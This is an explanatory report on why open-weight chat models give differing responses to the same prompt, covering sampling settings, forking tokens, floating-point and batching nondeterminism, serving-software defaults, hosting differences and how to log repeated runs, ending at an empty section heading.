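# How consistent open-weight chat models are when the same prompt is sampled repeatedly

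## What happens when a chat model answers the same prompt again

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next piece of text is. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer people in conversation. Some developers publish the parameters of their chat models, the billions of numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run them. These are called open-weight models, and they include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's models are closed, so people can use them only through a company's service. To run an open-weight model, a user loads its parameters into serving software such as vLLM, Ollama or Hugging Face Transformers, which generates the text.

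A chat model that receives the same prompt twice, each time in a fresh conversation, usually returns two different texts. Often only the phrasing differs, but the responses may also contain different ideas or numbers, or one may decline a request that the other fulfilled. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that most evaluation work still runs a model once per prompt and takes the result as the model's behaviour. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, recommend that researchers treat outputs as draws from a distribution instead of fixed measurements. In this report, a sample is one complete response to a prompt in a fresh conversation, and a response pool is all the samples from one model for one prompt under the same settings. How well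 one sample represents its pool depends on how much the samples differ, and in what respect.

### From next-token probabilities to whole responses

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The serving software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the draw produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give as the standard decomposition:

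P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The prompt and the parameters define a distribution over every possible response, and each sample is one draw from it. Haase and colleagues describe this distribution as peaked for factual and mathematical questions and as having many separate peaks for open-ended tasks.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is why long responses almost never repeat word for word. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact text is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. A model can give the same answer in nearly every sample and still almost never phrase it the same way twice, because a vast number of texts contain that answer.

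Most tokens in a response have little room to vary. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined more than a million tokens that the open-weight model Qwen3-8B generated while working through problems from a mathematics competition. For each token, they computed the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token is certain and 0.693 for a fair coin toss. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so the model had practically no alternative. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The near-certain tokens mostly finished a word or a formula, while the uncertain ones were often connecting words such as "however" or "suppose", where the reasoning could change direction. But a different choice at an uncertain token does not always change the reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*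 (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens have a role in planning the solution. Many of the others affect only the phrasing or a detail of the calculation.

### Temperature, top-p, greedy decoding and the random seed

Users can change how the software draws each token. The most familiar of these sampling settings is temperature, a positive number T that divides every logit before the softmax. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability becomes

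pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Sampling at temperature T = 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

Suppose a user asks for a metaphor about time, the response so far is "Time is a", and only three tokens can come next, with logits of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1.0 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
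|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2.0 | 60.2% | 78.5% |
| thief | 1.3 | 29.9% | 19.4% |
| tailor | 0.2 | 9.9% | 2.1% |

The probability that two independent samples contain the same noun is the sum of the squared shares, which is 46% at temperature 1.0 and 65% at 0.5. The tailor appears in about one sample in ten at temperature 1.0 and one in 47 at 0.5. The three tokens keep the same ranking by probability at any temperature.

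Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens. The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from that set. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1.0, the river and the thief together reach 90.1%, so the tailor drops out and the other two rise to 66.8% and 33.2%. Holtzman and colleagues introduced the method as nucleus sampling after experiments with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Drawing from GPT-2's full distribution gave incoherent text, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together made up a sizeable share of the total probability. Searching for the most probable continuation gave bland text that repeated itself.

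Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. Users normally request it by setting the temperature to 0, which software has to treat as a special case because the sampling formula divides by the temperature. In principle, greedy decoding gives one fixed response per prompt, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the response can still change with the batch size and the hardware.

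When a chat model samples its answer, the computer picks each token using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the random seed. The same seed, probabilities and software produce the same tokens. Running a prompt fifty times with one fixed seed can therefore produce fifty copies of the same answer, which don't show how much the model's answers vary.

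### How one token can commit the rest

The model computes the probabilities for each new token from all the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. After it writes "thief", a sentence about stolen years becomes more likely than one about currents. Earlier tokens also affect layout. A response that opens with a heading mark tends to continue in sections and bullet points, while one that opens with an ordinary sentence may stay in prose to the end.

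Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, use the term forking token for a token whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. For example, a story might begin with Billy waking up in either a hotel or a spaceship. They took one response to each prompt from the closed model GPT-3.5, substituted every alternative with a probability of at least 5% at each token, and generated 30 new continuations from each alternative. One question asked about an actress born on a certain date. Up to the 34th token, the correct name was the most frequent final answer. The response then named the wrong actress, and nearly all continuations from that point ended with her. At least one abrupt shift of this kind occurred in 63% of the responses in a letter puzzle, 43% in a test of general knowledge and none in a coin-flipping task. The figure for stories was 7%,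 but the prompt allowed only two endings, so changes of plot along the way did not count.

In open-weight models, the first token has been studied most closely. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) sampled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems at temperature 1.0 and found that the most likely opening token had an average probability of 0.653. These openers are words like "First" or "To", with hardly any content. Yet when Kim and No forced other openers and compared only the text after them, the continuations varied more in meaning than ordinary samples did.

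In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated the opener's influence from that of the text that usually follows it, using three open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They replaced "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" at the start of an existing chain, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue. For the smallest model, the remaining reasoning shrank from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. The opener's influence runs partly through attention, the mechanism by which earlier tokens feed into each new prediction. Blocking attention to the first token at a few sensitive positions closed 51 to 96% of the gap in length between openings. On a harder set of problems, replacing "First" or "To" with "Okay" after 50 tokens raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model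 from 58.6% to 78.1%.

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimate the average number of plausible next tokens as a response is generated. In open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, this number tends to fall as the response grows. When they replaced the model's own text with random tokens, the number jumped and then fell again as the model went on, so the decline seems to come from the model continuing its own text.

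Some features of a response can be predicted before the model generates its first token. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal states of open-weight models at the end of the prompt. The classifiers predicted, well above chance, the length of the response, which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The responses were greedy, meaning the model always picked the most likely next token, so the results don't show how often random sampling would change these features.

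The decision to refuse may be visible equally early. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) used only the probabilities of the first token to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary requests, greetings and thanks, with over 99% accuracy in three small open-weight models. But they labeled prompts mainly by type, and the harmful ones were blatant. Borderline requests, where samples are most likely to disagree, are harder to classify.

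### The levels at which two responses can agree

Whether two responses count as the same depends on what the reader compares. Seven levels are useful.

| Level | Two responses agree when | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | every character matches | one has an extra comma |
| Wording | they use largely the same words and phrases | "a good choice" / "well worth trying" |
| Idea | they have the same main content | time as a river / time as a thief |
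| Structure | they have the same layout and order of parts | a numbered list / two paragraphs |
| Final answer | they reach the same result | 14 / 16 |
| Decision to comply or refuse | both fulfil the request or both decline | instructions / an apology |
| Score | a grader gives both the same mark | 7 out of 10 / 9 out of 10 |

Two responses that differ only by a comma disagree on the first level but can agree on all the others. Two responses can also agree on the score, at the bottom of the table, and differ on the other levels, because two different wrong answers both get zero. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports separate agreement rates for two of these levels, the raw text and the extracted answer. Final answers are easy to compare when they are letters or numbers. Comparing ideas and structure requires a measure of similarity,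 and the choice of measure affects the result.

### When variation is welcome, and why consistent does not mean correct

How much a model's answers should vary depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight types according to which differences a user would find meaningful. A question with a single correct answer, such as a birth date, should get that answer every time. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, and repeated rolls of an imaginary die should give varying results. For a mathematical problem, the strategy may change but the solution should not. Stories should differ in plot or setting, since changing only the vocabulary leaves the user with the same story. The closed models tested in the paper did poorly at this kind of creative variation. When asked repeatedly for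 a metaphor involving time, they kept comparing it to a river.

Data extraction needs consistent output, as do questions with one answer, because a program that pulls dates out of contracts is useless if the dates change from run to run. Inconsistent refusals make a model less safe. If a model declines a dangerous request in 90% of samples, someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

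A consistent answer is not necessarily correct. A model that gives the same wrong date in all ten samples is more consistent than one that gives the right date in six. Consistency and correctness are easy to record separately on multiple-choice tests, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) treats them as distinct questions. Lowering the temperature does not help if the model ranks a wrong token first, because it only makes that token more likely to be chosen. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from the open-weight model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under greedy decoding. In one, the model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and went on to leave the birthday host out of the sum, whereas the word "invited" would have led to the right answer. In all three cases, the better token was already second or third in the model's ranking, and it came first only after an intervention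 that weakened the model's preference for common tokens. Ordinary greedy decoding would repeat the mistake every time, while random sampling would sometimes choose the better token.

Low probability also predicts error poorly, at least for opening words. When Kim and No forced answers to start with the 20th most likely opener, which had a probability of about one in 77,000, accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 87.7% for the most likely one.

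### What open weights allow

A downloaded model's parameters stay the same until the user replaces them, whereas a closed service can change its model without notice. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. If two response pools from a closed service differ, a change in the model is therefore always a possible explanation. A service can also withdraw a model. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) mainly used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was no longer available to the public by January 2024, but the study had repeated part of its work on open models, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, that others can still run.

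Running the weights locally also gives the user control over the settings. Closed services do not always offer a temperature setting, as Coqueret and colleagues note, and they combine the model with default settings and a system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's own). With local weights, the user can choose the settings and set or remove the system prompt. The user can also read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, whereas the closed services that Kainan and Zychlinski used returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Experiments that read or alter a model's internal states, such as those of Dong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, need the weights.

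Many developers publish the base model alongside the chat model. A base model has been pretrained on text but not trained to follow instructions, so comparing the two can show how the later training affected variation. Attributing a change to one stage of that training requires checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Yang and colleagues note that most releases, including Llama 3, don't include checkpoints, so they used OLMo-2, whose developers published them.

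## Setting up repeated runs so that their differences can be explained

Two responses to the same prompt may differ because the software drew different tokens, the computer rounded its sums differently, or someone changed the setup between runs. An experimenter can seldom tell which from the texts alone. To study the random draws, they have to keep the setup constant, measure the effect of rounding separately, and record everything else.

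### What to keep constant and what to vary

The weights are the first thing to specify, because a name such as Llama 3.1 8B can refer to several files that hold the same parameters at different precision, meaning a different number of bits per parameter. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has a wider range and fewer significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps many more digits, while quantized versions store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits. Converting a model to another file format may also alter the numbers slightly. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as a possible side effect of running Ollama, which loads its own converted copies.

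The chat template is the pattern of special markers that the software wraps around the system prompt and the user's message. It can change without any action by the user. For example, the Llama 3.2 template inserts the current date, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) discovered while preparing *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. When their runs extended over two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different output on different graphics processors (GPUs), but the change of date had caused the differences. Saving the complete token sequence that enters the model, including the system prompt, is the simplest protection against this kind of mistake.

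Every sampling setting needs an explicit value, because the defaults differ from program to program. Masoudian and colleagues list these defaults for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

| Software | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Repetition penalty | Maximum new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 | no limit |
| vLLM | 1.0 | 1.00 | off | 1.0 | 16 |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 0.6 | 0.90 | 50 | 1.0 | 20 |

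Top-k limits sampling to the k most probable tokens. A repetition penalty above 1.0 lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Leaving every setting at its default would mean comparing full responses from Ollama with the first 16 tokens from vLLM.

Reasoning models often have a further setting for how long they reason before answering. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition at the low level, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high.

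Each sample should start in a fresh conversation, because any earlier answer becomes part of the prompt. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) fed each answer from a local Llama model back into the next prompt at temperature 0.7. The average word overlap between answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63, where 1 means two answers use the same set of words.

Only the random seed should change from sample to sample. Fifty samples could use seeds 1 to 50, so that the experimenter can later regenerate sample 37 alone. This works only if the software ties its random numbers to the individual request. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that PyTorch's standard sampling function does not give repeatable draws when the software processes several requests together. The serving program SGLang therefore has a replacement that computes the random numbers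 for each request from that request's seed.

### The greedy control run

Even with these precautions, some of the variation in a response pool may come from rounding. To measure this in a control run, the experimenter sends the same prompt repeatedly with greedy decoding, using the same software and hardware and about as many simultaneous requests as in the sampled runs. Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so any difference between the outputs has another cause. If twenty greedy responses are identical, rounding probably contributes little, although a deviation that affects one response in ten would go unnoticed in a sample that small 12% of the time.

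In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) processed each text twice alone and then once in a batch, a group of requests that the GPU handles together. The most probable next token never differed between the two solo runs, so they could attribute any change in the batched run to batching.

They also found that a control can happen to show no effect from batching when other settings would show one. With texts of 512 tokens, batching did not change the scores of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct at any of the three batch sizes they tried. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. The control therefore has to use the same prompts and batch sizes as the experiment.

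### How a rounding error becomes a different word

A computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1.0 and 0.0016 first gives 1.0 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0 again. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

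Running a language model involves a vast number of such sums, and the batch size affects their order. A GPU has many cores that work in parallel. A large batch can keep them all busy with each core adding up whole sums. When the batch is small, the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals, which is faster but rounds at different points. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to three operations: matrix multiplication, attention and a normalization step. Standard GPU programs are not batch-invariant, meaning that the exact numbers computed for a request can change with how many others share its batch. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment, which users cannot see or control.

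Yuan and colleagues describe the mechanism differently, saying that the order of addition depends on which parallel threads run first and so could change even between two runs of one request. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for language models. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits each time, and it notes that generating text normally requires no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. The two solo runs of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty are consistent with this view. However, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found an exception in the serving program LMDeploy, which chooses between exactly tied tokens according to which parallel process finishes first.

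Rounding changes the text only where two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word in each run. A different word at the start of a response could turn an answer into a refusal.

Near-ties between the two most probable tokens are rare, but they could still change many long responses. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million token positions in three open-weight models. At about 1% of them, the most probable token was at most 10.5% more probable than the runner-up, which corresponds to a gap of 0.1 between their logits. Moving a BF16 model to another type of GPU typically shifted this gap by 0.063. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared batches of 1 and 32 in FP16 and found flips at 62 of 32,640 steps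 (0.19%), all where the gap was below 0.05. If flips occurred independently at that rate, 61% of 500-token responses would contain at least one.

After a flip, the responses diverge. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then sent them again under changing batch sizes. The two responses to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost no consecutive tokens matched after it.

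Higher precision helps because the rounding errors shrink while the gaps between token scores stay the same. In another test with the same model and number of steps, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

### How much greedy output varies

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per response. It received 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first divergence changed the wording and level of detail but not the truth of the sentence. Later divergences produced the other distinct texts. When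 the lab replaced the standard GPU programs with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 responses were the same.

Changing the hardware as well as the batch size can have larger effects, particularly in long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these configurations, in percentage points, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

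| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract is a standard deviation, so it implies a gap of more than 9 points between the best and worst runs. But each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Response length varied much more. The length of this model's response to a single AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the configurations, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On MATH500, more than 90% of its responses diverged somewhere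 in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Rounding also affects sampled responses. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how token probabilities shifted when they ran the same prompt alongside different prompts. The shifts were largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and results were similar across four open-weight models from different developers. A token in that range is neither almost certain to be drawn nor very unlikely, so a small shift can change which token is drawn even with a fixed seed.

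Rounding differences probably add little to the variation of a large response pool, because once rounding has changed a token, the rest of the response is in effect a new draw from the model, as if the seed had changed. Yuan and colleagues repeated part of their experiment at temperature 0.7 and averaged accuracy over many samples. For the Qwen-based reasoning model on AIME, the standard deviation of this average across six BF16 configurations was 1.72 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.37 with 64. They attribute such differences mainly to numerical precision. With 64 samples, however, the standard deviation was larger in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16, which they attribute to the small number of problems. Ordinary sampling error may therefore explain much of the spread.

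### Agreement rates on hosted models

Many users reach open-weight models through a hosting company and see only the output. Atil and colleagues ran questions from eight multiple-choice tasks ten times on each of five hosted models, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. They measured the total agreement rate (TAR) for both raw responses and extracted answers. TARr@N is the percentage of questions for which all N raw responses match character by character, and TARa@N is the percentage for which all N extracted answers match.

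The results for three of the tasks, with solved examples in the prompt, were as follows. Each cell gives TARa@10 first and TARr@10 second.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-4o (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a path return to its start? | 96.0 / 86.0 | 98.4 / 64.0 | 84.8 / 50.0 | 99.6 / 46.0 |
| Professional accounting | 89.0 / 52.1 | 69.5 / 0.0 | 23.4 / 0.7 | 66.7 / 4.6 |
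| College mathematics | 22.0 / 0.0 | 25.0 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 0.0 | 50.0 / 0.0 |

Answers agreed far more often than texts did, and agreement fell as responses became longer. Both measures are strict because one differing run out of ten counts as disagreement. If a model gave its usual answer to each question in 95% of runs, all ten answers would match on about 60% of questions (TARa@10). Rates based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

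On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst of the ten runs. The paper's larger figure, a gap of up to 70 points, is the difference between the share of questions a model answered correctly in at least one run and the share it answered correctly in all ten. For Mixtral on college mathematics, those shares were 75% and 3%, though no single run scored either.

Atil and colleagues could not inspect the hosted systems, and the low figures for Mixtral may have causes besides rounding. Their one local test suggests that the variation comes from the hosting, because Llama-3-8B gave deterministic output when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations. The title of the published version, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025), also emphasizes hosting.

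Nicholson compared local and hosted models directly, but the evidence is weak. At temperature 0, the ratio of distinct texts to runs was 0.093 for a local Llama model and 0.240 for OpenAI's closed gpt-4o-mini, with average word overlap of 0.966 and 0.893 respectively. The study used 20 or 30 runs per prompt, so identical responses would still give a ratio of 0.05 or 0.03, and the local result means about two or three distinct texts. The comparison changes both the model and where it runs, so it can't separate their effects. It is also unclear which local model was used, because the paper calls it llama3.1-8b in one place and the Llama 3 8B base model in another.

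### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to avoid the effect of batching is to process one request at a time, but that wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Developers have proposed several faster methods since 2025, including batch-invariant GPU programs, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Gond and colleagues report that both vLLM and SGLang have adopted this approach, so users no longer need to write such programs themselves. However, a new open-weight model benefits only if the serving software has batch-invariant versions of all the operations the model needs.

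LLM-42 (Gond et al.) generates tokens at normal speed and then checks them by recomputing them in groups of a fixed size, always in the same arrangement. If a token does not match, the software discards it and everything after it, then continues from the corrected text. Users can request this for individual prompts, whereas SGLang's deterministic mode slows down every request in the batch.

These methods don't ensure the same output on another type of GPU. For that, Yuan and colleagues recommend calculating in FP32. Their variant LayerCast stores the weights in BF16 to save memory and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. This makes flips rare but doesn't fix the order of addition. ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, also calculates in FP32, and it fixes the order of addition in the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation.

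| Method | What still differs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant programs | output on other types of GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 in Thinking Machines Lab's test; 24 to 36% less throughput in SGLang |
| LLM-42 | output on other types of GPU | 911 tokens per second instead of 931 when one request in 11 uses it |
| FP32 throughout | 2.2% of responses across twelve configurations | twice the memory and time of BF16 |
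| LayerCast | under 3.4% of responses across configurations | 34% less memory than FP32, but slower than ReproFuse |
| ReproFuse | at most 0.08% of responses across three GPU types | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

The percentages in the table come from different tests, but Cooper and colleagues compared three methods under the same conditions, using three models and four benchmarks on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. With ordinary BF16, greedy responses differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31 to 100% of problems. With LayerCast, the figure was at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, only one response differed. At one position, its two highest-scoring tokens were exactly tied on the H100 but not on the other GPUs, because of a tiny rounding difference in the attention step, which ReproFuse leaves unchanged.

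Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead fine-tuned small models to leave a larger gap between the two most probable tokens. This reduced the share of responses that differed between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The method doesn't help when measuring an existing model, because fine-tuning produces a different model.

For most studies of response pools, the batch-invariant mode of vLLM or SGLang on a single type of GPU is enough. This mode's slowdown of about a half matters much less to someone generating a few thousand responses than to a company with many customers.

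### A repeatable response is still one response

None of these methods shows what else the model might have answered. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and" one more ingredient. The model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Once the rounding problem is solved, greedy decoding picks "eggs" every time, and the output doesn't show that "butter" was almost as likely.

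Joshi and colleagues distinguish three aims: bitwise determinism, where every run gives exactly the same output; distributional reproducibility, where repeated experiments find the same frequencies of different outputs; and semantic stability, where the meaning stays the same even if the wording does not. They conclude that "deterministic inference kills" the ability to see a model's uncertainty and its rare failures. This is a sound objection to judging a model by one greedy response, but not to batch-invariant software as such, which can also sample at temperature 0.7 with fifty different seeds. Such a run is exactly repeatable and still gives fifty draws from the distribution. An experimenter studying variation needs distributional reproducibility, and exact repeatability mainly helps find out why two results disagree.

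### The same weights in different software

Moving a model from one serving program to another can change much more than the rounding. Masoudian and colleagues ran three small chat models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on six benchmarks in five software setups: vLLM, Ollama and three ways of using Hugging Face Transformers, one of them through the application framework LangChain. For each model and benchmark, they calculated the variance of the five scores, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The average variance was 0.00074 with greedy decoding, 0.00112 with identical sampling settings and 0.00190 with each program's defaults.

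Dividing the first number by the last gives the paper's main result, that the software accounts for about 39% of the variance a user would see with default settings. This percentage refers to differences in average scores between programs, not to differences among repeated samples. Masoudian and colleagues caution that the breakdown is not exact, because the software and the settings can influence each other. The software's effect also varies widely between models. Under greedy decoding, Ollama's scores differed from those of plain Transformers by an average of 0.055 for Llama but only 0.010 for Gemma.

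Some of the 39% may come from a setting after all. With greedy decoding, vLLM's scores nearly matched those of Transformers for Llama and Gemma, but differed by 0.025 for Qwen. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to vLLM's different method of calculation, but a difference in default repetition penalties may be a simpler explanation. According to their list of defaults, Transformers applies a penalty of 1.1 for Qwen and vLLM applies none, while neither program applies one for the other two models. They do not list the penalty among their settings for the greedy runs, though it affects greedy decoding as well as sampling.

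To investigate the causes more closely, Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in Transformers, vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, using greedy decoding, FP16 and one request at a time. The largest difference between engines was 16.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama.

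Most of that difference came from two hidden defaults in Ollama. The program added an extra start marker to prompts that the researchers had already put through the template, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Lowering the repetition penalty from Ollama's default of 1.1 to 1.0 raised the score by 11.7 points. Transformers, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp all scored between 78.2% and 78.5%.

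Smaller differences remained after such corrections, and no program was consistently better than the others. One cause was prefix caching, in which the software saves its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them for the next request that starts the same way. vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama all do this by default. Turning it off in Ollama raised the reasoning model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, by 3.5 points, or seven questions. Repeated sampling is especially affected because every sample after the first can reuse the saved prompt. Turning the cache off makes all the samples start from the same calculation.

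Two programs can also have similar scores but answer many questions differently. In both groups' experiments, the share of questions on which two programs disagreed was often much larger than the difference in their accuracy, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On the mathematics test above, Ollama and Transformers disagreed on 27.4% of the answers.

### The same weights at different hosts

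A hosting company chooses the software, hardware and precision for its customers. The benchmark *Token Arena* (2026) includes gpt-oss-120b at 19 endpoints (addresses where users can reach a model), although its list of these endpoints names 21 companies. They include Groq, Cerebras, Amazon and Microsoft, some of which run models on chips they designed. With this many hosts, there are many possible combinations of hardware and software.

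*Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers and covers 15 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b. All 15 matched the model they advertised, though one matched much less clearly than the rest. Five endpoints reported BF16 precision, two a 4-bit format, one FP16 and one an 8-bit format, while six did not report their precision. Prices ranged from $0.17 to $0.75 per million output tokens. Customers can be fairly confident that these hosts serve the right model, but not that they all run the same calculation.

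An experimenter should check the reasoning level before attributing a difference in scores to the host. Changing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning level from low to high changes its AIME score by 42 points, far more than any software effect described above.

### The run log

Researchers rarely publish enough information to trace such effects. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. A quarter of the papers had no accompanying code, and only 36% of that group named the software in the text. About 63% of the GitHub repositories that accompanied other papers specified the software environment.

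A log for a local experiment could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model file | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with revision number and checksum |
| Precision | BF16 weights and calculations |
| Software | vLLM 0.8.5, PyTorch 2.6.0, CUDA 12.6 |
| Hardware | one NVIDIA A100 |
| Batch size | 16 requests at a time |
| Optimizations | prefix caching off, batch-invariant mode off |
| Input | full token sequence, including template and system prompt |
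| Sampling settings | temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, top-k off, repetition penalty 1.0, at most 2,048 new tokens |
| Reasoning level | not available for this model |
| Seeds | 1 to 50, one per sample |
| End of response | end marker or token limit, for each sample |
| Greedy control | 20 runs, 3 distinct texts |

For a hosted model, Pape and colleagues recommend recording the company, the exact model name, the date, all the settings in the request and any version identifier in the reply. If the service passes each request to one of several hosts, the log should also include which host answered each request and whether the service retried any of them elsewhere. Otherwise, responses that seem to come from one model may come from several setups.

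## Measuring how alike responses are in content and structure

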